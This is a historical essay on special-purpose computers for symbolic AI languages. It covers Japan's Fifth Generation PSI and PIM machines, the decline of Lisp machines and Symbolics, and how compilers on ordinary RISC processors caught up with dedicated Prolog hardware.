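ICOT's programmers needed machines long before the project's parallel hardware existed, so the institute first built a workstation, the Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI). Its microcode executed KL0, a machine language close to Prolog. Mitsubishi Electric began selling the machine in 1986, according to *MELCOM PSI*, published by the computer museum of IPSJ, Japan's main computing society.

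The PSI's design resembled that of the Symbolics 3600. Each 40-bit word had 32 bits for data and 8 for a tag, which recorded the type of a value and whether a variable had a value yet. The processor's cycle time was 200 nanoseconds, about the same as the Symbolics 3640's. The main difference came from Prolog's backtracking, which requires several stacks that grow and shrink independently. The PSI therefore divided its address space into separate areas, each of which could hold one stack. It could take up to 80 megabytes of memory, a very large amount for a personal computer at the time.

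ICOT wrote the PSI's operating system, SIMPOS, entirely in ESP, an extended Prolog with objects, following the Lisp machines in using one language throughout. SIMPOS had windows, an editor and a library that any user's program could call. When it had grown to more than 200,000 lines, about a hundred PSIs were in use or on order for ICOT, its partner companies and universities.

Mitsubishi announced the desk-side PSI-II in 1987. The museum puts its performance at more than three times that of the first model, and Dally gives its speed as 300,000 LIPS, so the first PSI would have run at under 100,000. Another sequential machine, NEC's CHI, reached 500,000, and NEC rewrote the microcode to turn a version of it into a Lisp machine. By the time of the PSI-III, the last of these machines, the project had moved to KL1. *KL1 Pseudo Parallel System for PSI-III* describes microcode that imitated a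 parallel machine on this workstation. Programmers could write and test their programs there and use the rare, expensive parallel machines only for final runs.

The project's processors became smaller as well as faster. The processor took up more than ten circuit boards in the first PSI and three in the PSI-II. Furukawa estimated that the sequential speed of one of the project's processors quadrupled every three years.

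### Multi-PSI

The first parallel machines were PSIs wired together, so ICOT could reuse an existing processor and had to design only the network controller from scratch. The second version of the Multi-PSI had 64 PSI-II processors in a two-dimensional grid. Each had 80 megabytes of its own memory, about 5 gigabytes in all. A processor could read another's data only by sending a message.

Dally could not get exact figures at ICOT, but his impression was that sending a message, receiving one or switching between tasks took between 50 and 500 microseconds. A processor running at 300,000 LIPS could carry out 15 to 150 inferences in that time. A program with thousands of tiny goals would therefore lose more time than it saved if it sent them all over the grid. Hermenegildo thought the machine's main bottleneck was probably access to remote data rather than processor speed, and that the most important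 research problem was deciding which goals were big enough to be worth sending.

ICOT let the programmer and the operating system share the decision about where work should run. In KL1, notes about where a goal should run and how urgent it was were separate from the program's logic, so a programmer could change them without changing the result. The network also supported what ICOT called a power plane, in which programs addressed a virtual grid of processors. While a program ran, the system changed how that grid mapped onto the real one, giving busy regions more hardware. Dally considered this the machine's main innovation, but he also cited it as a solution that would not carry over to other kinds of parallel program.

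### The five Parallel Inference Machines

The project's final machines were the Parallel Inference Machines, or PIMs. At the time of Dally's visit ICOT was aiming for a single PIM with 1,024 processors. It ended up with five models that ran the same language on different hardware, in order to compare designs. *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* gives their specifications:

| Model | Processors | Arrangement | Instruction set | Cycle time |
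|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIM/p | 512 | 64 clusters of 8, hypercube network | RISC with macro calls | 60 ns (design) |
| PIM/m | 256 | Grid of single processors | Microcoded | 65 ns |
| PIM/c | 256 | 32 clusters of 8, crossbar switch | Microcoded | 50 ns (design) |
| PIM/k | 16 | 4 groups of 4, two levels of cache | RISC | 100 ns |
| PIM/i | 16 | 2 clusters of 8 | Long instruction words | 100 ns (design) |

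The models differed in whether they used microcode, which had seemed the natural technique for symbolic languages ten years earlier. PIM/m kept it so that it could run the Multi-PSI's software with little change. PIM/p and PIM/k used simple RISC instructions, and PIM/i packed several operations into each long instruction.

The largest parallel inference machine, PIM/p, was a response to the slow messages between the Multi-PSI's processors. Its 512 processors formed 64 clusters of eight. Processors in a cluster shared 256 megabytes of memory over a common bus, so one could pass a result to another by writing it to memory. Each processor had a 64-kilobyte cache, a small fast memory for recently used data. When a processor changed a word, the other caches in its cluster discarded their old copies. ICOT's engineers tuned this mechanism for KL1, in which a goal often waits for another processor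 to fill in a variable.

Two hypercube networks linked the machine's 64 clusters, and each processor had its own connection to them. The clusters can be given six-digit binary numbers so that a direct link joins any two whose numbers differ in exactly one digit. Each cluster therefore has six neighbours, and a message needs to cross at most six links. A message from cluster 000000 to cluster 000101, for example, needs to cross two.

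The processor had tags and an instruction for following a chain of references from one variable to another, both of which the project's earlier machines handled in microcode. For longer steps it had macro calls, which jumped to a short routine of simple instructions and back with very little overhead. These features were for KL1, but most of the machine was not specific to that language. Hermenegildo expected the PIMs to run parallel Prolog, Lisp and C fast as well, because he considered them essentially general-purpose computers.

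### PIMOS

The Multi-PSI and the PIMs shared an operating system, PIMOS, which ICOT wrote entirely in KL1. In logic programming, the body of a rule holds only if every goal in it holds, so if a user's program ran as an ordinary goal inside the operating system, one failure in it would bring down everything. PIMOS therefore put each program in a *shoen*, a group of goals that could fail without its parent failing. PIMOS could also control a shoen's priority.

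One central manager for hundreds of processors would have become a bottleneck, so PIMOS arranged its management tasks in a distributed hierarchy. It also had tools that showed how evenly a program spread its work across the processors. *Runtime Monitor of a Parallel Inference Machine PIM* describes one that plotted 256 processors on the vertical axis against time on the horizontal axis, and used colour to show each processor's load, so that programmers could spot idle processors.

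Hermenegildo liked the design but advised ICOT against putting many more people on it. He understood that ICOT would not have accepted a Unix machine with C as its native language as the project's outcome. He also pointed to the poor sales of other computers built around a single language, such as the Lisp machines.

### What the project had to show in 1992

ICOT demonstrated its results at a conference in Tokyo from 1 to 5 June 1992. The demonstration booklet's hardware chapter, *Parallel Inference System*, gives the speed of PIM/p as about 250 million reductions per second. A reduction commits one goal to a rule, so it is KL1's counterpart to a logical inference. On paper, this is two and a half times the bottom of the range MITI had announced and a quarter of the top.

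The booklet gets that number by multiplying the speed of a single processor, 300,000 to 600,000 reductions per second on `append`, by 512. It therefore holds only if all 512 processors join lists at full speed and never wait for one another. Furukawa's forecasts, which Kahaner summarizes, imply a lower figure. Furukawa expected a future board to run at 20 million LIPS, which he called 100 times faster than PIM. That implies 200,000 LIPS for each PIM processor, or about 100 million for PIM/p, at the bottom of the range. He expected that a machine the size of a large cabinet could reach a billion LIPS with the technology of about the year 2000.

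The processor count fell short too. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* claims "about 1,000 processors in total". The five models add up to 1,056, but no single program could use more than 512 of them.

The applications included theorem proving, circuit design, legal reasoning, natural language and the analysis of genetic data. ICOT reported that parallel programs ran from several dozen to several hundred times as fast as on one processor. The best documented case is MGTP, a theorem prover, which ICOT says ran 220 times as fast on 256 processors as on one. That is 86 per cent of the maximum possible, which is impressive for a program whose work does not divide into equal pieces in advance. Theorem proving by case analysis suits a parallel machine because different processors can take different cases and need to communicate little. ICOT also wrote that most of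 its applications sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors. That is hard to reconcile with its own lower figure, because a speedup of several dozen on 256 processors would leave most of the machine's capacity unused.

Speed-ups of this sort compare a machine with one of its own processors, so they show that the work was well spread but not that the program was fast. Hermenegildo pointed out in 1988 that final performance is the speed-up multiplied by the speed of one processor, and that a parallel system should at least beat a sequential one of similar cost. The record on one processor was less encouraging. Furukawa estimated that a PIM processor ran parallel programs only about two and a half times as fast as a Multi-PSI processor.

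McCarthy's forecast had been about right. ICOT built the parallel machines, but its larger ambition of making knowledge processing the main use of computers remained far off. In a June 1992 report, Shapiro, whose Concurrent Prolog had influenced GHC, concluded that ICOT had met its technological goals but had not shown that its approach was clearly superior.

The project closed in March 1993. ICOT had released much of its software free of charge, but the large KL1 programs ran only on a PSI, a Multi-PSI or a PIM, which few people outside the project had. MITI's two-year follow-on project therefore set out to move KL1 and PIMOS to ordinary Unix computers.

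## How ordinary workstations displaced the Lisp machines, 1984–1993

Lisp machine companies had to compete with ordinary computers several years before ICOT's machines did. By the mid-1980s Sun Microsystems and Apollo were selling workstations, single-user computers built around mass-produced microprocessors. Like the Lisp machines, they had large screens, windows and a mouse. Weinreb, the Symbolics co-founder, points out that Unix programs could also move between different makers' workstations, so a workstation company no longer had to write all its own software.

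In the early 1980s nobody considered ordinary workstations a serious platform for developing Lisp programs. Graylin and colleagues date the change to the middle of the decade. Faster microprocessors were part of the reason. Weinreb also credits new ways of implementing Lisp on conventional hardware, which he calls "not quite as good as ours, but good enough for most purposes".

### Checking types without special circuits

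Most processors number memory by the byte, and a Lisp system can start every object at an address divisible by 8. The last three bits of such an address are always zero, so the system can keep a tag there without giving up any address space. *Unaligned Data Trapping* (Zubkoff, 1990) describes this method in the Common Lisp that Zubkoff's employer, Lucid, sold for other companies' computers. On most of those computers, the bottom three bits of each 32-bit word held the tag. Tags 0 and 4 both meant a small integer, one for even numbers and the other for odd.

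In effect, the system stored every integer multiplied by four. It stored 5 as 20, which is 10100 in binary and ends in 100 (tag 4), and 6 as 24, which is 11000 and ends in 000 (tag 0). Adding the stored values gives 44, the stored form of 11, so an ordinary add instruction produces a correctly tagged answer. Compiled code can check both operands together by combining them with a bitwise OR and testing whether the last two bits of the result are zero. A checked addition then takes about five instructions (OR, test, branch, add, and branch on overflow), roughly half as many as the longhand version.

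Low tags also helped with pointers. If list cells have tag 1, the system stores a pointer to the cell at address 1000 as 1001. The program does not have to remove the tag, because a load instruction can add a constant to an address. To get the first element, it loads from the stored value minus 1. On many processors this load also checks the type, because they cannot load a 32-bit word from an address that is not a multiple of 4. If the value is the integer 5, stored as 20, the program tries to load from address 19. The processor interrupts it, and the Lisp system reports an error. Zubkoff recommended this as a way to get type checking that needed no extra instructions. The check cannot distinguish tag 1 from tag 5, so implementers had to assign tags carefully.

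Compilers also left out redundant checks even where the programmer had supplied no declarations. Once a program has confirmed that a value is a list cell, it can read the cell's first element without a second test, and several accesses to one array need only one check of the array's type.

### Gabriel's benchmarks

Richard Gabriel of Stanford ran the first broad comparison of Lisp systems from February 1981 to October 1984. *Performance and Evaluation of Lisp Systems* (Gabriel, 1985) describes twenty test programs and about a dozen systems, including the CADR, the Symbolics 3600, Xerox's machines, and Lisps for the VAX and the PDP-10. Gabriel sent the programs to the people who had built the systems and collected their timings. Some of the builders protested that the programs were unfair or unrepresentative, and one system administrator closed an account Gabriel was using because of a rumour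 that he was gathering proprietary information.

The smallest program, Tak, calls itself 63,609 times and does little besides compare and subtract small integers. By 1984 a 3600 had run it in about 0.6 seconds. Franz Lisp on a VAX 11/780 took 1.1 seconds using arithmetic that handled only small integers, and MacLisp on Stanford's PDP-10 took 0.56 with type declarations. So an ordinary mainframe could match the 3600 if the programmer declared the types, a step the 3600 did not require.

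Gabriel thought benchmark numbers meant little without an analysis of the system behind them. Small programs fit into a processor's cache better than large Lisp programs do, so they make machines with caches look too fast. Large programs have a different bias, because programmers have usually adapted them to the system they were written on.

His most useful observation is that most implementers compared their system's results with the others' and quietly went to work on improving it. Over the four years he saw some systems become two or three times as fast overall, and up to four times as fast on particular tests. He doesn't say how much of this happened on special machines. He writes that he respected systems based on "special hardware designed by wizards" but admired the ones on stock hardware more, because he had watched them gradually improve over the years.

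### How much time the tags took

Gabriel's timings compare whole systems, so they cannot show how much of a Lisp machine's lead came from its tag circuits. Steenkiste and Hennessy (1986), in *LISP on a Reduced-Instruction-Set-Processor*, measured how much time a processor without such circuits spent handling tags. They ported an existing compiler, Portable Standard Lisp, to MIPS-X, a RISC processor that Stanford had designed mainly from measurements of Pascal and C programs. The chip was not finished, so they used a simulator. Every MIPS-X instruction takes one cycle, so they calculated running times by counting instructions and the idle cycles after some of them. The eleven test programs included a small Lisp interpreter, a database retriever, part of the compiler and some of Gabriel's benchmarks.

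| Operation | Average share of running time |
|---|---|
| Procedure calls and returns | 24% |
| Reading list cells | 18% |
| Checking tags | 11% |
| Creating list cells | 11% |
| Arithmetic on numbers of any type | 6% |

These categories overlap, since an addition can include a tag check. Inserting and removing tags took about as long as checking them, which brought the total for tags to about 22 per cent of running time. So a processor that handled tags in no time would have run the programs at most 1.28 times as fast (1 divided by 0.78).

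That figure slightly understates the advantage of the Lisp machines, because Portable Standard Lisp did not check types when it read lists. Steenkiste and Hennessy found that adding those checks made the programs take 14.6 per cent longer on average. If all the extra time went on tags, eliminating tag handling would have made the programs 1.47 times as fast. Moon had found the Symbolics 3640 to be 2.1 times as fast as a Motorola 68020 at equal cycle times, on a different benchmark and against a different processor. Tag circuits probably explain less than half of that lead. The 3640's fast procedure calls and the quality of the 68020's compilers are likely sources of the rest.

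The worst result was for arithmetic. Adding two numbers in registers took one cycle without checks but 59 with type and overflow checks, because the compiler called a general routine every time. Switching to unchecked operations made Tak run 6.3 times as fast. Steenkiste and Hennessy preferred instead to test for small integers first, in the program itself, and call the general routine only if the test failed. This needs no new hardware, and with low tags it is the five-instruction sequence described above.

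Other savings were available in software. Creating a list cell took 19 cycles, again because of a procedure call. Keeping the address of the next free cell in a register, already tagged, would have cut the time spent creating cells from 11 per cent of running time to about 3 per cent. Reading a list cell took 2.75 cycles on average, one of which was used to remove the tag. Low tags would have made that cycle unnecessary, saving another 6 or 7 per cent. Together the two changes would have recovered about 14 per cent of the running time.

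Some tag checks were part of the program's logic rather than safety checks that a better compiler could remove. For example, a program that joins two lists must find the end of the first by testing whether the next item is a list cell. Steenkiste and Hennessy concluded that efficient tag checking would remain important even with full type declarations.

Steenkiste and Hennessy's counts also help explain how garbage collection became tolerable on ordinary processors. The 3600's collector moved objects while the program ran, so it had to check what the program read from memory. A collector that pauses briefly to clear out only recent objects only has to detect when the program puts the address of a new object into an old one, and the compiler can add a few instructions to record such changes. In their programs there were about 26 reads of a list cell for each cell created, but only one change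 to an existing cell for every three created. Reads were thus about eighty times as common as changes, so checking only the changes took little time. By the early 1990s many Common Lisp systems on ordinary hardware had collectors that did not noticeably interrupt the user.

### Tag instructions that few people used

Sun included a small piece of Lisp machine design in its SPARC processor. SPARC's tagged add instruction treated the last two bits of each operand as a tag, and interrupted the program if either tag was not zero. Weaver explains that this let SPARC add integers quickly, while a separate, slower routine handled other types. The feature required little extra circuitry.

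Lisp and Smalltalk implementers were unenthusiastic about small hardware additions for their languages. Mashey (2005), who worked on the MIPS processors, recalled in a newsgroup discussion that his company had asked them around 1988 whether any modest additions would help. They said MIPS should either build a complete machine for their language, which they did not expect it to do, or just make the processor fast. Some knew about SPARC's tagged-arithmetic instructions and had not used them. Their systems had to run on many processors, and they had already learned ways to keep type checks fast.

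Eliot Miranda, a Smalltalk implementer, gave an example in the same discussion. Peter Deutsch's Smalltalk system marked integers with the tag 11, but SPARC's tagged-arithmetic instructions required 00. Changing the tags throughout the system was not worth doing, because it would have sped up anything but tiny test programs by less than 10 per cent. Miranda would have used the instructions if the tag pattern had been adjustable.

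Processor designers also had reasons to be cautious. Mashey writes that interrupts were notorious for causing bugs in hardware and software, and that extra logic in the wrong place could slow down every instruction. His company would have accepted a cheap feature that had other uses, but could not justify an expensive one for the Lisp and Smalltalk market alone.

### Price and speed in 1988

Graylin and colleagues give 1988 prices of $36,000 to $125,000 for Symbolics 3600-series machines. They report that a Sun workstation started at $14,000 and ran Lisp well enough for development, but they don't provide timings. A report from the same year in *The Institute*, the news supplement of the engineering society IEEE, gives speeds as well as prices and describes three machines from Texas Instruments. Horton (1988) copied it into a newsgroup. One of the machines, the microExplorer, was an Apple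 Macintosh II with a board built around Texas Instruments' custom Lisp processor, the same chip as in the company's top model, the Explorer II.

| Machine | Price | Lisp speed (1984 Explorer = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer, 1984 | $40,000 | 1 |
| microExplorer, 1988 | $15,000–25,000 | about 2.5 |
| Explorer II | over $50,000 | about 5 |

Texas Instruments probably supplied the speeds. According to the report, the microExplorer ran Lisp faster than ordinary workstations at similar prices. If so, a workstation costing $15,000 to $25,000 ran Lisp at less than half the speed of an Explorer II, for less than half the price. Someone who only ran Lisp might have found the two about equally good value. But most buyers had other software to run, and many could not have spent $50,000 anyway. Hewlett-Packard and Digital Equipment both announced AI software for their workstations in early 1988.

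The best Lisp machines were still faster than the workstations that were taking their customers.

### Symbolics' decline

Graylin and colleagues give Symbolics' revenue for the three fiscal years from its peak:

| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6 million | $12.6 million | $114.2 million |
| 1987 | $82.1 million | $21.6 million | $103.7 million |
| 1988 | $55.6 million | $25.5 million | $81.1 million |

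Product revenue fell by 45 per cent in two years, while revenue from services such as training and consulting doubled. The magazine report that Horton copied gives fiscal 1987 sales of $104 million, which agrees with the table, and a loss of more than $25 million. It is the only source for the size of the loss, but Weinreb confirms that the company had negative earnings from 1987 to 1989. Symbolics lost another $4.5 million and $2.7 million in the first two quarters of fiscal 1988. The magazine reported six losing quarters in a row, which would mean that the losses began right after the record year of 1986.

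In December 1986 the Symbolics board hired Brian Sear as chief operating officer. He cut staff and research spending. He also wanted to sell hardware and software separately and market them as widely as Sun did. Noftsker, the founder who ran the company, wanted to keep selling expensive machines for symbolic programs, and the engineers supported him. In January 1988 the board forced both men out.

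By then Symbolics was trying to reach customers who would not buy a $50,000 computer. A spokesman told *The Institute* it would offer full machines for the most demanding users, Lisp processor boards for personal computers and workstations, and software for conventional processors. Its Lisp chip, Ivory, was due in August 1988, and Graylin and colleagues say the generation of machines based on it was about two years late. The first board went into the Macintosh. Symbolics later gave up making processors and used Digital's Alpha chip. Weinreb, who left in 1988 to found a company that made a database system for C++, says Symbolics kept choosing the wrong computers to plug into.

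Lisp Machines, Inc. went bankrupt in 1987, sales of Texas Instruments and Xerox machines were slow by early 1988, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993. Graylin and colleagues conclude that cheap, adequate Lisp on Sun's Unix machines eventually drove every Lisp machine maker out of the market.

### What caused the failure

Weinreb credits the workstations' success to their low price, a good enough Lisp, and the growing stock of other software for Unix. He thinks the software mattered most to customers who wanted to run a finished application. They often needed it to work alongside other programs or had to spread the cost of the computer over several programs, but few software companies wanted to write for a machine that only Lisp programmers owned.

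The dates support the view that price and software mattered more than speed. By 1988, Symbolics had lost nearly half its product revenue, though its best machines were still faster than workstations. Part of that loss may reflect its falling prices rather than fewer machines sold. The growth in services also fits Weinreb's account, if existing owners kept paying for help while new buyers went elsewhere.

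The evidence fits equally well with a market that had run out of buyers. Graylin and colleagues argue that Symbolics had sold a machine to almost everyone who wanted one and could pay $100,000. They quote an industry newsletter's speculation that there might be more Lisp machines than experienced Lisp programmers. Weinreb calls this hyperbole and says people at the company did think about a wider market. Symbolics never reached one, so the two accounts differ mainly over what the company was trying to do.

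Symbolics may also have declined because it sold too few computers to pay for the newest chip technology, a disadvantage that Moon had expected to last. Weinreb says that Symbolics struggled to keep up with Intel, Motorola and IBM, and the two-year delay to Ivory is consistent with that. But slow progress in chips can't explain the whole industry's decline. Texas Instruments, one of the world's largest chip makers, had its own Lisp processor on the market before Symbolics did, and its machines still sold slowly.

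Falling demand for AI is harder to separate from competition by workstations, because both would have reduced sales of Lisp machines. Weinreb dates the backlash against expert systems to around 1988, more than a year after Symbolics began losing money, but the *Boston Globe* had already run a story headed "Tough Times for Pioneers in Artificial Intelligence" in September 1986. Cuts in DARPA funding in the late 1980s also hit many of Symbolics' customers. Sales of Lisp for workstations would be the best test. If they rose while Lisp machine sales fell, customers were switching hardware, and if both fell, they were giving up on Lisp. The new AI software from Hewlett-Packard and Digital suggests that those companies expected some demand in 1988, but an announcement is weak evidence of sales.

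Management made things worse at Symbolics. Graylin and colleagues report that the company built its own monitors, spent twice the industry average on research in 1987, and designed its machines in Massachusetts but made them in California. Weinreb agrees with much of this and adds that Symbolics signed long leases on offices and a factory that it turned out not to need. The company also treated people who doubted its assumptions as outsiders. These errors help explain why Symbolics got into trouble so quickly and responded slowly, but not why Xerox and Texas Instruments, which had different managers and other businesses to support them, also had trouble selling Lisp machines. Conventional hardware did not guarantee success either, as Weinreb points out by asking why Apollo failed.

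Graylin and colleagues think the best chance Symbolics missed was to sell its software without the computer. Customers were asking for this between 1986 and 1988, but the company did not fully switch until 1993. In the mid-1980s the board had also cancelled a project with Intel to run Symbolics' Lisp programs on the 386, Intel's processor for personal computers. Weinreb is less hopeful about such a change. Symbolics did produce a Lisp for the PC, called CLOE, and worked with other Lisp companies so that customers could write a program on its machines and deliver it on ordinary ones, but he thinks interest in Lisp had by then declined too far for that to help.

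## How ordinary processors caught up with the Prolog and inference machines, 1988–1995

Researchers measured how ordinary processors caught up with specialized Prolog processors. Two groups that built such processors worked out how much each special circuit contributed, and Van Roy's survey presents their results alongside the speeds of Prolog systems on ordinary computers. Van Roy was not neutral, since he wrote the compiler for one of the specialized processors, but the best result in his survey came from someone else's compiler on an ordinary chip.

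### What the special circuits were worth

The Knowledge Crunching Machine, or KCM, came from ECRC, a research centre that several European computer companies supported. Siemens built it, and the first prototypes ran in July 1988. The KCM was a processor for one user that attached to a Unix workstation and ran Prolog for it. Each word had 64 bits, half for the value and half for the tag. Its Prolog circuits made it 1.60 times as fast as it would have been without them:

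| KCM feature | Gain in speed |
|---|---|
| 16-way branch on the types of two values | 23.1% |
| Flags that change what an instruction does | 11.4% |
| Following chains of references | 10.0% |
| Recording values on the trail | 7.2% |
| Loading terms | 5.7% |
| Creating and restoring choice points | 2.3% |
| All | 59.7% |

The first feature replaced the series of type tests that unification needs on an ordinary processor. A unit in the KCM used the tags of both values to jump straight to one of sixteen microcode routines. It worked out the destination during the last step of following references, so the jump took almost no extra time. The flags also saved tests. One recorded whether the program was taking apart an existing structure or building a new one, so the same instruction could do either job.

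The KCM's choice-point circuit helped surprisingly little, given how much of Prolog's memory traffic choice points cause. The machine also delayed creating choice points for as long as it could, which probably left little work for the circuit.

The other processor, the VLSI-BAM, came from the University of California at Berkeley, where Alvin Despain and Yale Patt had started the Aquarius project in 1983. Their first machine, the PLM, executed the WAM, Warren's instruction set for Prolog, in microcode. By the end of the decade the group had changed its approach, and the VLSI-BAM was a RISC processor with a few circuits added for Prolog. The designers wanted to find out which additions were worth making, so that designers of other machines could use the results. They did not expect a university chip to be the fastest available.

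| VLSI-BAM feature | Gain in speed | Share of active chip area |
|---|---|---|
| Fast branches on tags | 18.9% | 1.6% |
| Double-width path to memory | 17.1% | 1.9% |
| Tag and segment mapping | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Multi-cycle and conditional instructions | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| Constants that carry their own tags | 7.9% | 2.2% |
| Overflow detection in arithmetic | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| All | 70.1% | 10.6% |

The individual features' gains do not add up to the total because the features affect one another. Branches on tags could go two or three ways in one instruction. The Berkeley group found that, with a good compiler, wider branches brought no further benefit in general unification. The memory path moved two words at once, which sped up choice points but would have helped programs in any language. The useful feature that needed the least hardware was the logic for multi-cycle and conditional instructions.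 It could insert extra steps into the processor's pipeline or cancel an instruction already there, and the processor used it to follow references and to write to the trail only when necessary.

The two designs had little in common, yet their Prolog circuits gave similar gains of 60 and 70 per cent. On Steenkiste and Hennessy's figures, tag circuits could have gained somewhat less for Lisp, which is expected because Prolog also needs unification and backtracking. A 70 per cent gain looks good for a tenth of a chip, but the Berkeley project had an even better result. Its VLSI-BAM ran the same Prolog programs in a third of the clock cycles that the group's earlier single-chip version of the PLM had needed, and Van Roy attributes that gain to better compilation.

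### Speed per megahertz

Van Roy compares systems on five small programs that Warren had used in 1977. He divides each system's speed by that of Warren's compiler on the DEC-10 mainframe, then takes the harmonic mean of the five ratios so that one very high ratio doesn't dominate. The last column below is this mean divided by the system's clock rate.

| Prolog system | Processor | Clock (MHz) | Speed (DEC-10 = 1) | Speed per MHz |
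|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESP | PSI-II (special) | 6.45 | 16 | 2.5 |
| KCM-SEPIA | KCM (special) | 12.5 | 32 | 2.6 |
| Aquarius | VLSI-BAM (special) | 20 | 72 | 3.6 |
| SICStus 2.1 | MIPS R3000 (ordinary) | 25 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Aquarius | MIPS R3000 (ordinary) | 25 | 71 | 2.8 |
| Parma | MIPS R3000 (ordinary) | 25 | 140 | 5.6 |

MIPS designed the R3000, a RISC processor, without Prolog in mind. On it, SICStus Prolog, a widely used system that interpreted WAM-style instructions, was slower than any of the three special machines. Aquarius, the compiler from the Berkeley project, ran about seven times as fast as SICStus on the same model of workstation. Andrew Taylor's Parma was twice as fast as Aquarius. Van Roy writes that Parma and the VLSI-BAM had the same clock rate, but his table gives 25 megahertz for Parma and 20 for the VLSI-BAM. Adjusted for clock rate, Parma did 1.6 times as much per cycle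 on the R3000 as Aquarius did on the VLSI-BAM, which had circuits for Prolog.

The same figures roughly separate the effect of hardware from that of software. Aquarius did 1.3 times as much work per cycle on the VLSI-BAM as on the R3000, while switching from Aquarius to Parma on an R3000 gained a factor of 2. The 1.3 may be too low, because the VLSI-BAM figure dates from 1991 and Aquarius was developed for two more years before its release in April 1993. But even the 1.70 that the Berkeley group measured on its own chip is smaller than the gain from switching to Parma.

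The comparison between machines is less reliable than the comparison between compilers. At the same 25 megahertz, Aquarius scored 71 on a DECstation with an R3000 and 29 on a Sun SPARCstation. This 2.4-fold gap between two ordinary workstations is larger than any speedup that Prolog circuits achieved. Van Roy points to the faster memory system of the R3000 machines, and adds that computers with identical processors, clocks and cache sizes can still perform differently because of details such as write buffer size.

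### How Parma's compiler worked

Parma got its speed by analysing the whole program before translating it. The technique, abstract interpretation, runs a program on descriptions of values instead of on the values themselves.

If every call to `append` from the rest of the program supplies two complete lists and an unknown for the result, the analyser starts with the description "complete list, complete list, new unknown" and tries both of `append`'s rules on it. The first rule makes no further calls. The second calls `append` again with the rest of the first list, the same second list, and a new unknown for the rest of the result. The rest of a complete list is also complete, so this call fits the starting description and the analyser stops after one round. The description holds for every call to `append`, even if the running program makes thousands.

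The compiler can now leave out much of the general machinery:

1. The first argument is never an unknown, so the program does not have to test for that case or follow a chain of references to reach the list.
2. The third argument is always an unknown, so the compiler drops the code for taking apart an existing list there.
3. Only one pointer leads to that unknown, which removes most of the work of giving it a value.

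The third saving was in how programs give values to unknowns. In the WAM, an unknown is a memory cell that points to itself. To give it a value, a program follows any references, checks whether the trail must record the change, and then stores the value. Joachim Beer had noticed in 1988 that most unknowns receive a value almost immediately after the program creates them, usually because they are a procedure's output. If nothing else refers to the cell, the program can leave it blank and later fill it with a single store instruction. Aquarius sometimes returned the output in a register instead, with no memory cell. This let it run some recursive functions on integers faster than C versions built with popular compilers. When Van Roy announced the result on a Prolog newsgroup in February 1991, one reader objected that he was obviously not comparing like with like.

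Parma and Aquarius differed mainly in how precisely they could describe a program's data. Aquarius could establish that a value contained no unknowns but not that it was a list, so its programs still tested for lists as they ran. Parma could describe lists, and structures up to four levels deep. It also tracked whether two variables might refer to the same cell. Taylor measured the effect of each part of the analysis on programs of 100 to 1,000 lines. Knowledge of lists and structures made them 22 per cent faster, knowledge of reference chains 14 per cent, blank unknowns 12 per cent, and knowledge of when the trail was unnecessary 8 per cent.

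Two of these gains came from avoiding work that the KCM sped up with special circuits. The KCM gained 10.0 per cent from its circuits for following references and 7.2 per cent from those for the trail. Parma gained 14 and 8 per cent by proving that much of the same work was unnecessary. The programs and machines differed, so the numbers are close partly by luck. But the overlap explains why Van Roy concludes that better analysis reduces the need for special hardware, since a circuit is less useful when the compiler has already removed operations that it would speed up.

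Chris Mellish had been working on such analysis since 1981, but this progress took until about 1990. According to Van Roy, commercial companies cared more about debuggers, libraries and links to other languages, and many researchers wrongly thought analysis impractical. The WAM was also an obstacle, because each of its instructions combined several steps and a compiler that found one step unnecessary could not remove it alone. Parma and Aquarius avoided this problem by translating Prolog into much smaller steps. Processors that executed the WAM in microcode had the same limitation built in. The first RISC processors for Prolog, in the late 1980s, had it too, because no suitable compiler existed and they ran WAM instructions that their builders had expanded into simpler ones.

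### How far the small benchmarks can be trusted

Van Roy says his comparison indicates only the trend. The five programs are tiny, and one is naive reverse, which everyone had tuned their systems for. Parma's results ranged from 350 times the speed of the DEC-10 on a sorting program to 59 times on a database query.

Larger programs gain less from analysis, partly because they spend more of their time in built-in operations that the compiler cannot improve. Parma's analysis made programs of under 100 lines 3.0 times as fast and those of 100 to 1,000 lines 2.1 times as fast. The figures for Aquarius were 1.5 and 1.2. Aquarius's analysis therefore sped up medium-sized programs less than the VLSI-BAM's special circuits did, while Parma's sped them up somewhat more. This evidence counts against special hardware only if a very good compiler is available, and neither compiler was in wide use in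 1993.

Hitachi added microcode memory and tag circuits for Prolog to a superminicomputer that ran at about 43 megahertz. Aquarius performed about as well on a 25-megahertz desktop SPARCstation without any such circuits. Xenologic, a company that grew out of the Berkeley project, sold the PLM as a coprocessor for Sun workstations, but according to Van Roy, weak system software kept it from succeeding commercially.

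Researchers outside these projects reached the same view at about the same time. In his University of Wisconsin doctoral thesis, *A Characterization of Prolog Execution*, Friedman (1992) used eleven larger test programs to see where Prolog spent its time on a simple processor. He wrote that special Prolog machines had provided only a short-lived advantage and that designing another was now hard to justify, because ordinary RISC processors gave performance of the same order and served every other purpose too. He argued that demand for conventional languages improved those processors faster than the builders of a single-language machine could match, and he recommended small additions to ordinary processors instead. Van Roy (1995) wrote in a newsletter that Prolog hardware design had died down since 1990 because compilers and ordinary processors had improved so fast that building Prolog machines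 was less interesting.

### The verdicts on Japan's project in 1992

ICOT, the institute that ran Japan's Fifth Generation project, asked for outside opinions as the project was ending, and visiting researchers wrote evaluations after its closing conference in June 1992. Several of them discussed whether ICOT should have built its own hardware.

David Warren, who designed the WAM and was by then at the University of Bristol, praised ICOT in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* for passing 100 million logical inferences per second (LIPS). He recalled that when the project was announced, Prolog ran at 40,000 LIPS at best and large parallel machines hardly existed. He compared building an entire machine and operating system around one parallel logic language to climbing Everest or landing on the Moon. He also noted that an inference in KL1, the project's language, did less work than one in Prolog.

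He argued that any advantage from experimental special-purpose machines was likely to disappear quickly because commercial computers kept improving. Advanced RISC processors already matched or beat the PSI workstations that ICOT had built to run logic programs. He thought that if ICOT moved its software to commercial parallel computers such as the Sequent Symmetry, they might perform nearly as well as its Parallel Inference Machines (PIMs).

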